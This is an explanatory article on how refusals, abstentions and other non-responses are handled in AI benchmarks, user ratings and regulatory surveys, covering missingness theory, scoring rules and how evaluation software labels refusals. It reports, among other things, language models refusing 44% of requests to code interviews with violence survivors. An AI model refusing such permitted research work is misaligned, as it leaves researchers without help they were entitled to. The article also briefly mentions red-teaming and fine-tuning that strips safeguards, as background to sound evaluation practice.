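# Treatment of non-response and refusals in AI evaluation and user feedback data

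## What counts as non-response, and why its cause matters

Much of what researchers and regulators know about AI systems comes from records such as answers to test questions, users' ratings of chats, logs of attempted attacks, and reports of accidents. Non-response is the absence of a usable answer, rating or report where the record has a place for one. Survey statisticians have dealt with it for decades, because people skip questions or never send the form back. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, complicate the problem because they can also decline to answer, and evaluators often want to find out whether they will.

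Records of different events can end up as the same empty cell in a spreadsheet, as four invented examples show. In a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule), a model replies that it cannot help with a question about growing viruses in cell culture. A user gets a recipe from a chatbot and closes the window without clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A red-teamer, someone whose job is to get harmful output from a model before others do, tries three phrasings of a request and gives up. A hospital files a report about a faulty triage tool and enters "unknown" for the number of patients affected.

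### Causes of a gap

A refusal is a model's decision not to carry out a request for policy or safety reasons. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) distinguishes refusals from technical denials because a refusal carries a moral judgment that the model learned or its developer built in. An abstention is a model's statement that it does not know the answer or lacks the information to give one. "I can't help with making that compound" and "I don't know that compound's boiling point" both leave the answer missing from the data, but only the abstention describes what the model knows.

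In a classifier block, a separate filter stops the request or the response, so the model under test gives no answer of its own. If the developer has set up a fallback, a second model answers instead, and the record looks complete even though the model named in it did not write the answer. Non-response also includes technical failures, such as timeouts and exceeded rate limits, and output that the scoring program cannot read. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a test of language models that grade other models' work, separates unreadable output, where the model finished a response, from refusals, which it defines as cases where the provider halted the call before any judgment existed. Each provider flags a refusal with its own code, so a program that recognised only one provider's code would report a refusal rate (refusals divided by all requests put to the model) of zero for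 every other provider.

People also leave gaps, and their reasons are harder to infer. *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests* (Robinson, Tax and colleagues, 2023) describes a fraud reviewer who cannot decide how to label an email and returns a null label, and a user who scrolls past a recommended item. The null label at least indicates that the case was hard, whereas the user may have disliked the item or never noticed it. An explicit "decline to answer" is closer to the null label than to silence, because a company that ticks that box on a questionnaire has presumably read the question.

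Some cells are empty because the judges were never asked, so these gaps don't reflect anything the judges did. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran out of credit with a provider partway through, so two of their judges stopped after 44 and 170 of the 260 comparisons in one task. Before any judge saw the questions, they had also removed ill-posed factual ones whose only defensible answer is a refusal.

### Missing records and missing fields

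If a hospital files a report without a patient count, an analyst can still use the other fields (the date, the product, the type of harm) to compare it with complete reports, and can work out what share of all reports lack the count. If the hospital files nothing, the analyst has no fields to compare and no row to count. Survey statisticians call a missing field item non-response and a missing record unit non-response. Missing records are usually the worse problem because the file doesn't show how many there are.

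Data handling can turn an empty field into a missing record. An unrated chat is a record with an empty field for as long as the company keeps all its chats, but it is a missing record in a feedback file that holds only rated chats. Analysts' exclusion rules can have the same effect. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), a study of what happens when researchers steer a model towards a chosen personality, gave a Llama model a questionnaire 15 times and got 37 refusals among 1,500 answers. The study left these as missing rather than filling them in. It scored a personality factor only if at least 14 of its 16 answers were valid, and it dropped any profile with an unscored factor. This removed five of the 15 profiles, although only 2.5% of the answers were refusals.

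### Rubin's three mechanisms

According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), researchers before 1976 commonly assumed that data were missing entirely by chance. In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin recommended modeling the process that causes data to be missing, and the standard classification of such processes goes back to his paper.

Let Y be the value of interest, such as a user's rating of a chat. Let R be 1 if the record includes Y and 0 if it does not. Let X be everything else in the record, such as the chat's length and topic.

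Values are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap depends on nothing relevant, recorded or unrecorded:

P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1)

Robinson and colleagues give the example of a human annotator who labels items in random order and leaves the rest unlabelled at the end of the day. The missing labels shrink the data set, which they call a volume effect, but should not change the mix of examples much, which would be an imbalance effect.

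Values are missing at random if the chance of a gap depends only on things that the record holds:

P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1 | X)

The name "missing at random" confuses people because the missing ratings may follow a strong pattern. Suppose users rate long coding sessions far less often than short chats, but within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating. The raw average then over-represents short chats. An analyst can correct this by averaging within each group and weighting by the group's share of all chats. In *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) make this assumption for user scores, conditional on user traits and features of the question and answer. They also require every kind of chat to have some chance of a rating, because a kind that nobody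 ever rates has no observed ratings from which to estimate the missing ones. They note that the assumption may fail if something outside these variables affects whether people respond.

Values are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even after allowing for X. Users who got a bad answer might leave in annoyance, whatever the length of the chat. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) simulate an extreme case in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*. They take a table of models' answers to test questions, pick some questions at random, and delete every wrong answer to them. If 600 of 1,000 models got one of these questions wrong, the table would show 400 correct answers to it and no errors. An analyst who left out the missing answers would then mistake one of the harder questions for one of the easiest.

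In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out that Rubin's 1976 paper does not mention "missing completely at random", and that his "missing at random" concerned only the pattern of gaps that occurred. Most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. In *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this stronger version because it is the one that supports consistency, meaning that an estimate gets closer to the truth as the data grow.

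Mathur and colleagues also stress that the missingness mechanism depends on the chosen set of variables. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), language models assigned thematic codes to interviews with survivors of firearm violence. On average, the models refused 44% of requests, mainly because they deemed the survivors' descriptions too graphic. In a table that holds only the codes, the missing entries are very likely missing not at random, since codes for graphic violence are the most likely to be absent. But the researchers also have the transcripts. A measure of how graphic each passage is might account for most of the refusals, and adding it to X would bring the data closer to missing at random.

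Mathur and colleagues show that adding a variable can create a violation, even when that variable is fully recorded. In their analysis of a Stockholm health survey, income appeared to be such a variable, and including it moved the estimated effects towards zero.

Knowing why a response is missing does not settle its missingness mechanism. Qu and colleagues list safety refusals with rate limits as failures external to the model and simulate them as missing completely at random. Later in the same appendix, they cite questions that trigger safety mechanisms as part of the motivation for a simulation in which wrong answers go missing. Both are assumptions, and missing completely at random looks hard to defend for refusals.

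### What the observed data can and cannot reveal

Data can sometimes rule out the first mechanism. If the share of missing values differs between recorded groups by more than chance would explain, the values are not missing completely at random. In *JudgeSense*, one judge, Claude Sonnet, refused 24.7% of its calls on a task built from passages about Covid-19 and none on the three other tasks, a difference that chance would not explain. Bellibatlu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the lost verdicts are not missing at random. They may well be right, but the difference between tasks does not establish it. The task is recorded, so if refusals depended on the task alone, the verdicts would still be missing at random.

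Telling the second mechanism from the third is a different sort of problem, because the evidence that would decide it is exactly what is missing. Take 1,000 chats of the same length and topic, with 160 thumbs up, 40 thumbs down and 800 blanks. Here are two accounts of how that could have come about:

- Every user has a 20% chance of leaving a rating, whatever they thought of the chat. Of the 1,000 users, 800 were satisfied.
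- Satisfied users leave a rating 32% of the time and dissatisfied users 8% of the time. Of the 1,000 users, 500 were satisfied (32% of 500 is 160, and 8% of 500 is 40).

Both accounts produce the same file, though true satisfaction is 80% in one and 50% in the other. Collecting more chats of the same kind would not help, and splitting them by country or time of day would leave the same ambiguity within each group. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that for any model in which gaps depend on the missing values, there is another in which they do not and which fits the observed data equally well. The two models give different predictions for the missing values. *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021) states that nobody can determine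 empirically whether the values in a given data set are missing at random.

Information from outside the file can settle which of the two mechanisms is at work. A company could phone a random sample of the users who didn't respond, and an evaluator could check the server log to see whether a blank came from a timeout. Without such information, choosing between the mechanisms is a judgment about how people or models behave.

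### Four treatments and the target quantity

An analyst can drop a non-response, count it as a failure or a success, replace it with an estimate, or keep it as a separate category. Suppose a model answers 72 of 100 questions correctly, answers 8 incorrectly, and refuses 20.

| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 72 of 80, or 90% | How accurate is the model when it answers? |
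| Count as failures | 72 of 100, or 72% | How often does a person who asks get a correct answer? |
| Count as successes | 92 of 100, or 92% | How often does the model avoid giving a wrong answer? |
| Fill in, guessing that half would have been right | 82 of 100, or 82% | How much does the model know? |
| Keep as a category | 72% right, 8% wrong, 20% refused | What does the model do when asked? |

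None of these figures is a mistake. The mistake is to compute one and report it as the answer to another row's question, which is easy to do when all of them go by the name of accuracy. The remedy is to state the target quantity first, that is, the exact number that the analyst wants to estimate. (The 72% and the 92% also serve as bounds, the lowest and highest results possible if the model had answered everything.)

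The right way to handle non-response depends on what is being measured. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in which the model picks one of two options, drops refusals and unreadable output in its main analysis. In an alternative analysis, it replaces them with the most common response to the same question. This assumes that the refused answers would have followed the majority, a strong assumption for a benchmark about differences in values. Dropping them avoids that assumption, but the score then covers only the questions to which the model gave a usable answer.

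Bellibatlu and colleagues score a judge by the share of items on which it gives the same verdict under two wordings of the same instruction. Counting a refusal as disagreement would treat the judge as having given two conflicting verdicts, when it had given at most one. Keeping refusal as a third possible verdict would be worse, in their view, because a judge that refused everything would get a perfect score. So they dropped refused items from the main score and reported refusal rates next to it. They acknowledge two drawbacks: different judges are then scored on different sets of items, and a rewording can itself cause a judge to refuse. Their objection applies to a third label in a consistency score, not to a separate category in a plain table of outcomes, although a separate category raises its own statistical problems when used in a regression.

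### When a refusal is missing data

Only one row of the table treats the refusals as missing data. The other four have complete data, because the evaluator knows that the model answered 80 of the 100 questions and refused the other 20. A refusal is an observed behaviour, but it becomes a missing value when the evaluator wants to measure something the refusal hides, such as what the model knows.

In the notation used earlier, Y depends on what is being measured. If Y is whether the model refused, then R equals 1 for every request and no values are missing, so dropping refusals throws away data. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) makes this point about bias tests that filter out refusals before scoring the content of the answers. Such a test cannot detect a model that refuses some groups more often than others, even when refusals are rare. *RAW* (2026) treats refusal as the cause under study, so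 it also needs refusals kept in the data. A model given the same prompt many times may refuse on some occasions and answer on others, and the study uses that variation as a substitute for a randomised experiment to estimate how much worse off a refusal leaves the user.

If the target is what the model knows, Y becomes the answer the model would have given had it not refused. The standard theory, as Mathur and colleagues set it out, assumes that every missing value has a definite underlying value, whether or not anyone sees it. This seems reasonable for an unrated chat, since the user probably had some opinion of the recipe. It is less clear for a refused question, because the evaluator could rephrase the question, switch off the safeguards, or test a version of the model that never had refusal training, and these might well produce different answers. The assumption is even harder to apply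 to the abandoned red-team attempt, because whether it "would have succeeded" depends on whether the red-teamer would have stopped after ten more tries or a thousand. Until the analyst fixes that number, the missing outcome has no definite value.

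## Keeping non-response as a category of its own

Whether to keep non-response as a separate category depends mainly on the purpose of the analysis. For prediction it is usually a good choice, because knowing that a company declined to answer may help forecast what happens to it next. For estimating an effect, such as how much a safety filter reduces harm, it is usually a bad choice unless the filter was assigned to chats at random. Without random assignment, a fair comparison requires the missing values themselves, which a non-response category does not supply.

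### How the missing-indicator method works

If a question has a few fixed answers, such as "yes" and "no", the analyst adds "declined" as another, and a regression treats the three as separate groups. Numerical answers take more work, since a regression cannot multiply a coefficient by a blank. *Is Dummy Variable Adjustment Ever Good for Missing Data?* (Allison, 2022) describes the procedure for these, dummy variable adjustment, which is also called the missing-indicator method. Suppose a regulator asks four deployers (companies that put AI systems to use) how many failures they had last year. Three answer 0, 1 and 5, and the fourth declines.

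1. The analyst creates an indicator M, which is 1 for the deployer that declined and 0 for the others.
2. The analyst fills the blank with a constant, for instance 2, the average of the three answers.
3. The filled-in count X and the indicator M both go into the regression, along with any other predictors Z, such as company size:

Y = a + bX + gM + dZ + error

The choice of constant changes g but not b or d. If the constant is the average, g is the difference in outcome between a deployer that declined and one of the same size with an average count. The 2 is only a placeholder for the fourth deployer's failures, because g offsets any error in it. The method keeps every record and works with any kind of regression.

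### What silence adds to a prediction

In an invented example, a regulator asks each of the 1,000 deployers on a register whether it has had failures in the past, then finds out which have a serious failure in the following year.

| Answer about past failures | Deployers | Later serious failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| No | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| Declined | 200 | 24 | 12% |
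| All | 1,000 | 58 | 5.8% |

The 12% failure rate among companies that declined to answer shows up only if they are kept as a separate category. Dropping them loses 24 of the 58 failures and leaves the regulator with no forecast for the next company that declines. Merging them with the "no" group gives 38 failures among 900 deployers, or 4.2%, which is twice the rate for companies that said no and about a third of the rate for those that declined.

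The difference matters if the regulator can carry out 300 inspections. With the separate category, inspectors visit every company that said yes or declined, and reach 44 of the 58 that will fail. With the merged category, they visit the 100 that said yes and 200 picked at random from the other 900, and can expect to reach about 28.

Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, explain why a method with a poor reputation in statistics can predict well. Their example is a model that predicts severe brain injury from a patient's use of anticoagulants. Patients with a brain injury are less able to report their medication, so a blank makes an injury more likely. A forecaster could then aim at either of two probabilities:

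- Pr(Y | X_obs), the chance of the outcome given the recorded values
- Pr(Y | X_obs, M), the chance of the outcome given the recorded values and the pattern of gaps

For a deployer that declined to answer the regulator's one question, Pr(Y | X_obs) is 5.8%, the rate among all deployers, and Pr(Y | X_obs, M) is 12%. For a deployer that answered "no", Pr(Y | X_obs, M) is 2%, and Pr(Y | X_obs) is the rate among all deployers with a clean past, including those that declined to answer. The regulator cannot compute that rate without knowing which of the deployers that declined have a clean past.

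Standard methods try to estimate Pr(Y | X_obs), but they may never estimate it correctly when values are missing not at random. Pr(Y | X_obs, M) involves only things the regulator can see, so with enough data a forecaster can estimate it correctly under any mechanism that produces gaps in the predictors. Catoire and colleagues credit part of this result to Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume, who showed in 2020 that it holds when forecasters fit a separate model to each pattern of gaps.

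Fitting a separate model to each pattern soon becomes impractical, because a questionnaire with 20 questions has over a million possible patterns of gaps. The missing-indicator method is a simpler approximation that adds one term per question. Van Ness, Halpin-Gregorio and colleagues (2022) analysed these terms in linear regression in *The Missing Indicator Method*. With a single predictor, the indicator has no effect on predictions when the predictor is present. When the predictor is missing, the fitted model predicts the average outcome among the missing cases, which is the 12% in the register. With several predictors, if the gaps are completely random and carry no information about the outcome, the best coefficient for each indicator is zero and the other coefficients don't change. An unnecessary indicator therefore does no harm in a very large data set.

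Adding indicators for missing values can hurt a model's performance in a smaller dataset. Van Ness and colleagues simulated 10,000 records with 1,000 predictors each, and found that linear models did worse with an indicator for every predictor when most of the missing values were uninformative, because the extra terms fitted noise. They propose testing each indicator against the outcome and keeping only those with a detectable relationship. They made the test lenient because they judged that leaving out a useful indicator does more harm than keeping a useless one.

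They also tried the method on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, which covered 17 clinical variables and had gaps that arose in ordinary care. The tasks were to predict death in hospital, discharge within seven days, and which of 25 conditions a patient had. Indicators improved logistic regression and neural networks on all three tasks. The indicators made less difference to decision-tree models when every gap was filled with the average, probably because a tree can isolate the filled-in value by splitting just above and just below it. The indicators did not make predictions worse in any of these tests.

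The theory and the tests both deal with cases where predictors are missing but the outcome is known for everyone. The regulator's 12% also depends on knowing every company's outcome. If companies that decline to discuss past failures also conceal later ones, the true rate is higher than 12%, and the register would not show by how much.

### When the reasons for declining change

Now suppose a court ruling makes lawyers nervous, and 400 of the 700 deployers that used to say "no" start declining on legal advice. Their systems are as safe as before, so 2% of these deployers, or eight, later have a serious failure. The declined category now holds 600 deployers and 32 failures, a rate of 5.3%.

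A model built on the earlier data would predict 72 failures in this group, more than twice the real number. Refitting the model would correct the forecast, but declining would still not indicate a higher risk of failure, since the group's 5.3% failure rate is slightly below the average for the whole register. The merged category is unchanged, with 38 failures among 900 deployers. Merging gives a less informative figure than a separate category does, but the merged figure stays accurate when different companies decline, while the separate one is reliable only as long as companies decline for the same reasons.

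*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) describes the same problem in health care, where a sudden change in clerical practice alters the data even if patients are as healthy as before. It also shows that indicators can turn this into a more familiar problem, covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but each input still carries the same risk. That result does not help the regulator, because the risk attached to "declined" has changed. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) proposes decision trees that rely less on values likely to be absent, but acknowledges that a change in the pattern of gaps may degrade both those trees and models with indicators.

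A model that treats non-response as its own category can also become less accurate when the data become more complete. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022), a simulation of clinical prediction models, includes a case where whether a value was missing depended on the outcome while researchers were building the model, but every record was complete once doctors used it. Adding an indicator for missing values then made the predicted risks too low on average. This could happen with the register if a new law forced all deployers to answer truthfully. Suppose 100 of the former decliners say "no", and 12 of them later fail. The "no" group now has 26 failures among 800 deployers, or 3.3%, but the model still predicts 2%.

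Van Ness and colleagues could not have detected either problem in the hospital records, because they trained and tested their models on data from one hospital's database. Their results are good evidence that missing values can be informative, but much weaker evidence that they stay informative. A regulator can at least monitor the share of deployers that decline to answer, which is known as soon as the questionnaires come back. If that share jumps from 20% to 60%, the regulator has reason to distrust the old failure rate a year before the new failures are reported.

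### Why a separate category distorts an estimated effect

The second invented example is a safety filter that has no effect. A company applies it to 80% of its high-risk chats and 20% of its low-risk ones. With or without the filter, 20% of high-risk chats and 5% of low-risk chats end in harm.

| Chats | With filter | Harmful | Without filter | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
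| Low-risk | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 170 (17%) | 1,000 | 80 (8%) |

In the bottom row, the filter seems to raise the rate of harm by 9 points because the company uses it more often on high-risk chats. This makes risk level a confounder, meaning that it affects both which chats get the filter and how they turn out. Comparing filtered and unfiltered chats at the same risk level gives the correct answer of zero.

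Suppose next that a logging fault wipes the risk level from a random half of the chats. An analyst who keeps "unrecorded" as a third risk level has 500 high-risk chats, 500 low-risk chats and 1,000 unrecorded ones. The difference is zero in both recorded groups. The unrecorded group still mixes high-risk and low-risk chats, so the 9-point difference remains there. Averaging the three groups by size gives a false effect of 4.5 points. An ordinary regression would give about 5.5, because it puts more weight on groups in which the filter is evenly split. If the analyst drops the unrecorded chats instead, the estimated effect is zero.

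The separate category produced a false effect even though the fault was completely random, which is the least harmful way for data to go missing. Collecting more chats would only make the analyst more confident in that effect. The category still works well for prediction. The right forecast for a new chat with no risk level is 17% if it has a filter and 8% if it doesn't. The mistake is to attribute the difference between those forecasts to the filter.

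Dropping incomplete records is not always safe either. Suppose staff look up the risk level for every harmful chat that had the filter, because each one triggers an inquiry, but for only half of all other chats. Among high-risk chats with a recorded risk level, the harm rate is now 160 of 480 with the filter (33%) and 20 of 100 without it (20%), so dropping the rest makes a filter with no effect look harmful. Whether a risk level is missing depends only on the filter and the outcome, which are both recorded, so the risk levels are missing at random. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values and combines the results, can recover the true effect of zero.

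### The case against the method and its exceptions

Greenland and Finkle (1995) reported this kind of bias in *A Critical Look at Methods for Handling Missing Covariates*, after reviewing earlier results and running simulations with logistic regression. They found that the missing-indicator method could be severely biased even when values were missing completely at random, and that dropping incomplete subjects could work better. In data from a real study of endometrial cancer, multiple imputation and the simple methods gave meaningfully different results for age at first menstruation. They advised epidemiologists to avoid the missing-indicator method and to use more sophisticated techniques whenever a large share of the data is missing.

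A year later, *Indicator and stratification methods for missing explanatory variables in multiple linear regression* (Jones, 1996) derived the exact size of the bias for ordinary regression. Jones examined the version with a numerical indicator and the version that puts missing cases in a group of their own, as in the filter example. He found "unacceptably large biases in practical situations" and advised against both in general. Dropping incomplete cases was unbiased in many situations, though it often wastes data.

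Both results are compatible with the findings on prediction. Greenland and Finkle, like Jones, assessed whether regression coefficients were estimated correctly. Van Ness and colleagues assessed whether predictions were accurate. They cite the medical literature's warnings about biased coefficients and limit their own claims to prediction.

The method also gives sound estimates of effects in two situations. One is a randomised trial. Allison explains that the bias arises only if the variable with gaps is correlated with other variables in the model, and randomisation removes the correlation that matters. If the company had assigned its filter by coin toss, the unrecorded group would contain the same mix of high-risk and low-risk chats with the filter as without it. The harm rate in that group would be about 12.5% either way, so the estimated effect would correctly be zero. This works whatever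 the reason for the gaps, provided that the filter doesn't influence whether staff record the risk level. If they record it after seeing what the filter did, random assignment no longer protects against bias.

Allison checked this with 1,000 simulated trials of 200 participants each. When he deleted half of the participants' starting measurements at random, the missing-indicator method, multiple imputation and maximum likelihood all recovered the treatment effect. He then deleted every starting measurement below the average, an extreme case of values missing not at random. All three methods still recovered the effect, and the missing-indicator method was the most precise, with a standard error of 0.30 against 0.38 for the other two. He calls the simulation exploratory because it used one sample size and one simple model.

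Recommendations for handling missing covariates in randomised trials still vary, as Zhang, Si and Dziak (2025) note in *How to manage missing covariates in randomized controlled trials*. One likely reason is that most studies of the subject have used non-randomised data, as *Imputation of missing covariate in randomized controlled trials with a continuous outcome* points out. Advice that suits the way the company actually used the filter would then be wrongly applied to a company that assigned the filter at random.

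The other situation is when a question does not apply to some respondents. Allison's example is a study of depression that asks about marital satisfaction when 30% of the participants are unmarried. The unmarried participants have no true value to impute, and an indicator for "unmarried" describes them correctly. In his simulation of such a case, two effects each had a true size of 2.0. The missing-indicator method estimated both at 2.01, while multiple imputation and maximum likelihood gave estimates between 1.78 and 1.85. The same issue arises when a company with no human reviewers is asked how often human reviewers overrule an AI system.

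### Why each reason needs its own code

Both exceptions depend on knowing why a value is absent, and many data sets do not record the reason because they use the same code for every gap. Suppose the regulator's register grows by 400 deployers. Of these, 300 never received the questionnaire, and 6% of them later fail. The other 100 replied that they do not know whether they have had failures, and 10% of them later fail. If these 400 share a "missing" code with the 200 decliners, the code covers 600 deployers and 52 failures, a rate of 8.7%. That rate is higher than the 6% for companies that never received the questionnaire and lower than the 12% for companies that declined to answer.

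The shared rate can also change when the companies have not. If the regulator reaches the 300 the following year and they all answer yes or no, the code shrinks to 300 deployers with 34 failures, and its rate rises to 11.3%. Someone comparing the two annual figures might conclude that not answering had become a stronger sign of failure, but the rate rose only because the regulator found the right addresses.

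The codes also need different treatments. "Not asked" marks a gap that the regulator created. If the regulator chose at random whom to ask, those answers are missing completely at random, and an analyst can drop or impute them without introducing bias. "Does not know" may mean that a company keeps no record of failures, which could itself be a warning sign. A company that "declined" probably does know the answer. Imputing its answer from those of similar companies assumes that its decision to decline was unrelated to the answer it withheld.

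The same problem affects data from human reviewers if an unsure reviewer's null label has the same code as an item that nobody reached. An item nobody reached is worth sending out again, but one that a reviewer was unsure about will probably come back null a second time. Robinson and colleagues describe how a system that requests labels for the items with the least certain predictions can get stuck in this way, repeatedly requesting labels in an area where few ever arrive.

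Even a code with only one meaning can cover very different groups. *Missing data in microrandomized trials*, on trials that repeatedly randomise the same participants, cites evidence that people with very high and very low incomes may be especially likely to leave questions about income blank. An average for a single "declined" category would describe neither group. The companies that declined to answer the regulator might likewise include reckless ones with a lot to hide and careful ones whose lawyers forbid any answer, and a rate of 12% could be wrong for both.

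Finer codes can create small groups with unstable rates, and extra indicators can fit noise. That is a reason to combine codes during the analysis, once the analyst has seen how many cases each one holds, rather than on the form, because cases recorded under a single code can't be separated later.

### When respondents exploit the treatment of silence

So far the deployers have paid no attention to how the regulator treats a blank answer. Once they know, some will change their answers. If the regulator merges silence with "no", each of the 100 companies that would have admitted to past failures can decline to answer and move from a group with a 20% failure rate to one with a rate near 4%. If all 100 do so, the merged group contains every company on the register, and the regulator learns nothing from the question.

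A separate category reduces the temptation to decline instead of saying yes, but doesn't remove it. With a failure rate of 12%, the declined group still looks safer than the group that said yes. If the same 100 companies decline instead, the declined group grows to 300 deployers with 44 failures, a rate of 14.7%, and no companies remain in the group that said yes.

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses college admissions as its example. Applicants may submit scores from the SAT, the ACT or both, so an applicant who did badly on the SAT can pretend never to have taken it. If all applicants reported every score, the college should admit an applicant who took only the ACT and scored high, and reject one with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. The college cannot act on that difference, because the second applicant can withhold the SAT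 score and look the same as the first. In this example, the rule with the fewest errors rejects both.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a decision rule truthful if nobody can get a better result by hiding something. For the regulator, this means treating a company that declines to answer at least as severely as one that says yes. The rule removes the incentive to hide failures, but it also disadvantages people who are silent for innocent reasons, like the applicant who took only the ACT and did well.

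Economists reached a similar conclusion about sellers. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller whose closed boxes each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or understate the number, but cannot lie. If a label reads "at least six", a buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Knowing this, every seller with any apples states the full number. Similarly, deployers with a clean past would gain by saying so. As they left the group that declined to answer, that group's failure rate would rise until only companies with something to hide remained.

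Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal data about a product but cannot falsify it. The buyer's best response is extreme scepticism, and the salesman's best response to that is to disclose everything. Milgrom states that the buyer must be able to detect when the salesman is withholding something. In a variation, the buyer has time to consider only a few pieces of data. The salesman then picks the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. A company that selects a few safety tests to publish is in much the same position as that salesman.

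The argument weakens when some people have nothing to disclose. Suppose that of 100 companies (invented again), 50 have never run a certain safety test, 25 have run it and passed, and 25 have run it and failed. Those that passed say so, and the other 75 stay silent. If half of the untested systems would fail, 50 of the 75 silent companies have a system that fails. A reader who cannot tell the two kinds of silence apart should put each silent company's chance of failure at 67%, which is too low for those that failed the test and too high for those that never ran it. If the untested companies could prove that they had never run the test, readers would know that the companies still silent had failed. This is another reason to separate "does not know" from "declined", but it works only if someone can check the answers, because a company with a bad result would otherwise tick "does not know".

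The worst-case reading of silence is therefore fair only to the extent that innocent reasons for it are rare. In the earlier example, after the lawyers' advice, it would treat 600 deployers as having admitted to past failures, although their failure rate was 5.3%. Krishnaswamy and colleagues observe that withholding is a problem only when some values are missing for ordinary reasons, since otherwise the decision-maker could reject anyone who left a blank. A regulator could make ordinary reasons rarer, for example by guaranteeing that answers will not be used as evidence in a lawsuit, before holding silence against a company.

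## How a refused or missing answer gets its label

Separate codes for refusals, abstentions and technical failures help only if each response gets the right one. In most AI tests, a program labels the responses. A refusal can lose its label in any of the several pieces of software it passes through before reaching the score table.

### What the interface returns

A refusal can reach the test software in several forms. The model may write a polite sentence, which looks to a program like any other text, or return nothing. The provider may cut the response off and attach a code for the reason, such as "content_filter". The request may also fail with an error message. FutureSearch, whose software runs a language model on each row of a table, marks a row as failed if the model refuses it, with the message "Content policy violation". FutureSearch says it does not retry the row because the model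 will consistently refuse the same input. *RAW* instead assumes that a model's response to the same prompt can vary.

Inspect is the test software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). When it receives a "content_filter" code, by default it scores whatever the model had produced by then instead of treating the code as an error, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*. The score is typically zero, which UK AISI calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task".

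Evaluators can turn on an option that treats these refusals as errors. This makes them visible, but it also changes the average, because Inspect excludes failed samples from the calculation (a sample is one test question). If the run continued after errors, the option would normally raise accuracy from 72% to 90% for the earlier model with 72 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 20 refusals. The option only catches refusals that carry the provider's code, so a refusal written as ordinary text still goes to the scorer.

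### What enters the average

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* counts a sample as wrong if the model under test produces an unreadable output, but excludes the sample from the average if the unreadable output comes from the grader, a second model that marks the answers.

| Event | What Inspect records by default | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The provider sends a refusal code | The scorer's verdict on any partial output | Usually counts as 0 |
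| The reply is empty (text-matching scorers) | Incorrect, with the reason "no_response" | Counts as 0 |
| The reply lacks the required answer format | Incorrect, with the reason "invalid_response_format" | Counts as 0 |
| The grader's verdict is unreadable | Unscored, with the reason "grader_failed" | Left out |
| The scoring program crashes | An error, which stops the run unless the evaluator allows errors | Left out |

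In AISI's example, four samples produce one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%, based on two samples.

Inspect has a label for missing answers, NOANSWER, which a scorer can give to an empty reply or a refusal it has detected. The default averaging step converts both NOANSWER and INCORRECT to 0 before it calculates accuracy. According to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, this happens even when the model answers each question only once. A custom label, such as "refused", also becomes 0 unless the evaluator supplies a conversion. To count refusals afterwards, an evaluator has to go back to the logs of individual runs, which include a reason only if the scorer recorded one.

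Scorers can also count a refusal as an answer. One scorer in UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* marks a reply correct if the target text appears anywhere in it. If the question is which poison comes from castor beans, it would mark "I can't discuss ricin" correct. A sample scorer in the same documentation takes the last number in the reply as the answer, so it would record a refusal that ends with a helpline number as a wrong answer.

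The test program lm-evaluation-harness works in four steps, according to its *custom scorers* page. It filters each reply to extract an answer, compares the answer with a reference, combines repeated runs of the same question, and aggregates the results into a single number such as the mean. An exact-match score gives credit only for text that equals the reference, so a refusal would normally count as a wrong answer. By default, the program scores only the first of any repeated runs, so a model that refuses the first time and answers correctly the next 63 times would get no credit for that question.

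Evaluators can apply a strict and a flexible extraction rule to the same replies and compare the results. A strict rule that looks for "The answer is" followed by a number would miss "It comes to 42". A large gap between the two results suggests a formatting problem, but evaluators cannot tell from either result how many of the remaining failures were refusals.

### Phrase lists and length rules

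The simplest way to detect a refusal written as ordinary text is to search for phrases from a list. *SLDR* (2026), a study of defences against malicious fine-tuning (further training that removes a model's safeguards), uses six: "can not", "cannot", "can't", "sorry", "it is not" and "it's important to". Any reply that contains one of them counts as a refusal, which would include a recipe that begins "It's important to preheat the oven." *sudoLLM* (2025) gives a similar example, a helpful medical answer that opens with "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling". The researchers had told their models to refuse with one fixed sentence, but the models varied the wording so much that the researchers gave up on phrase matching.

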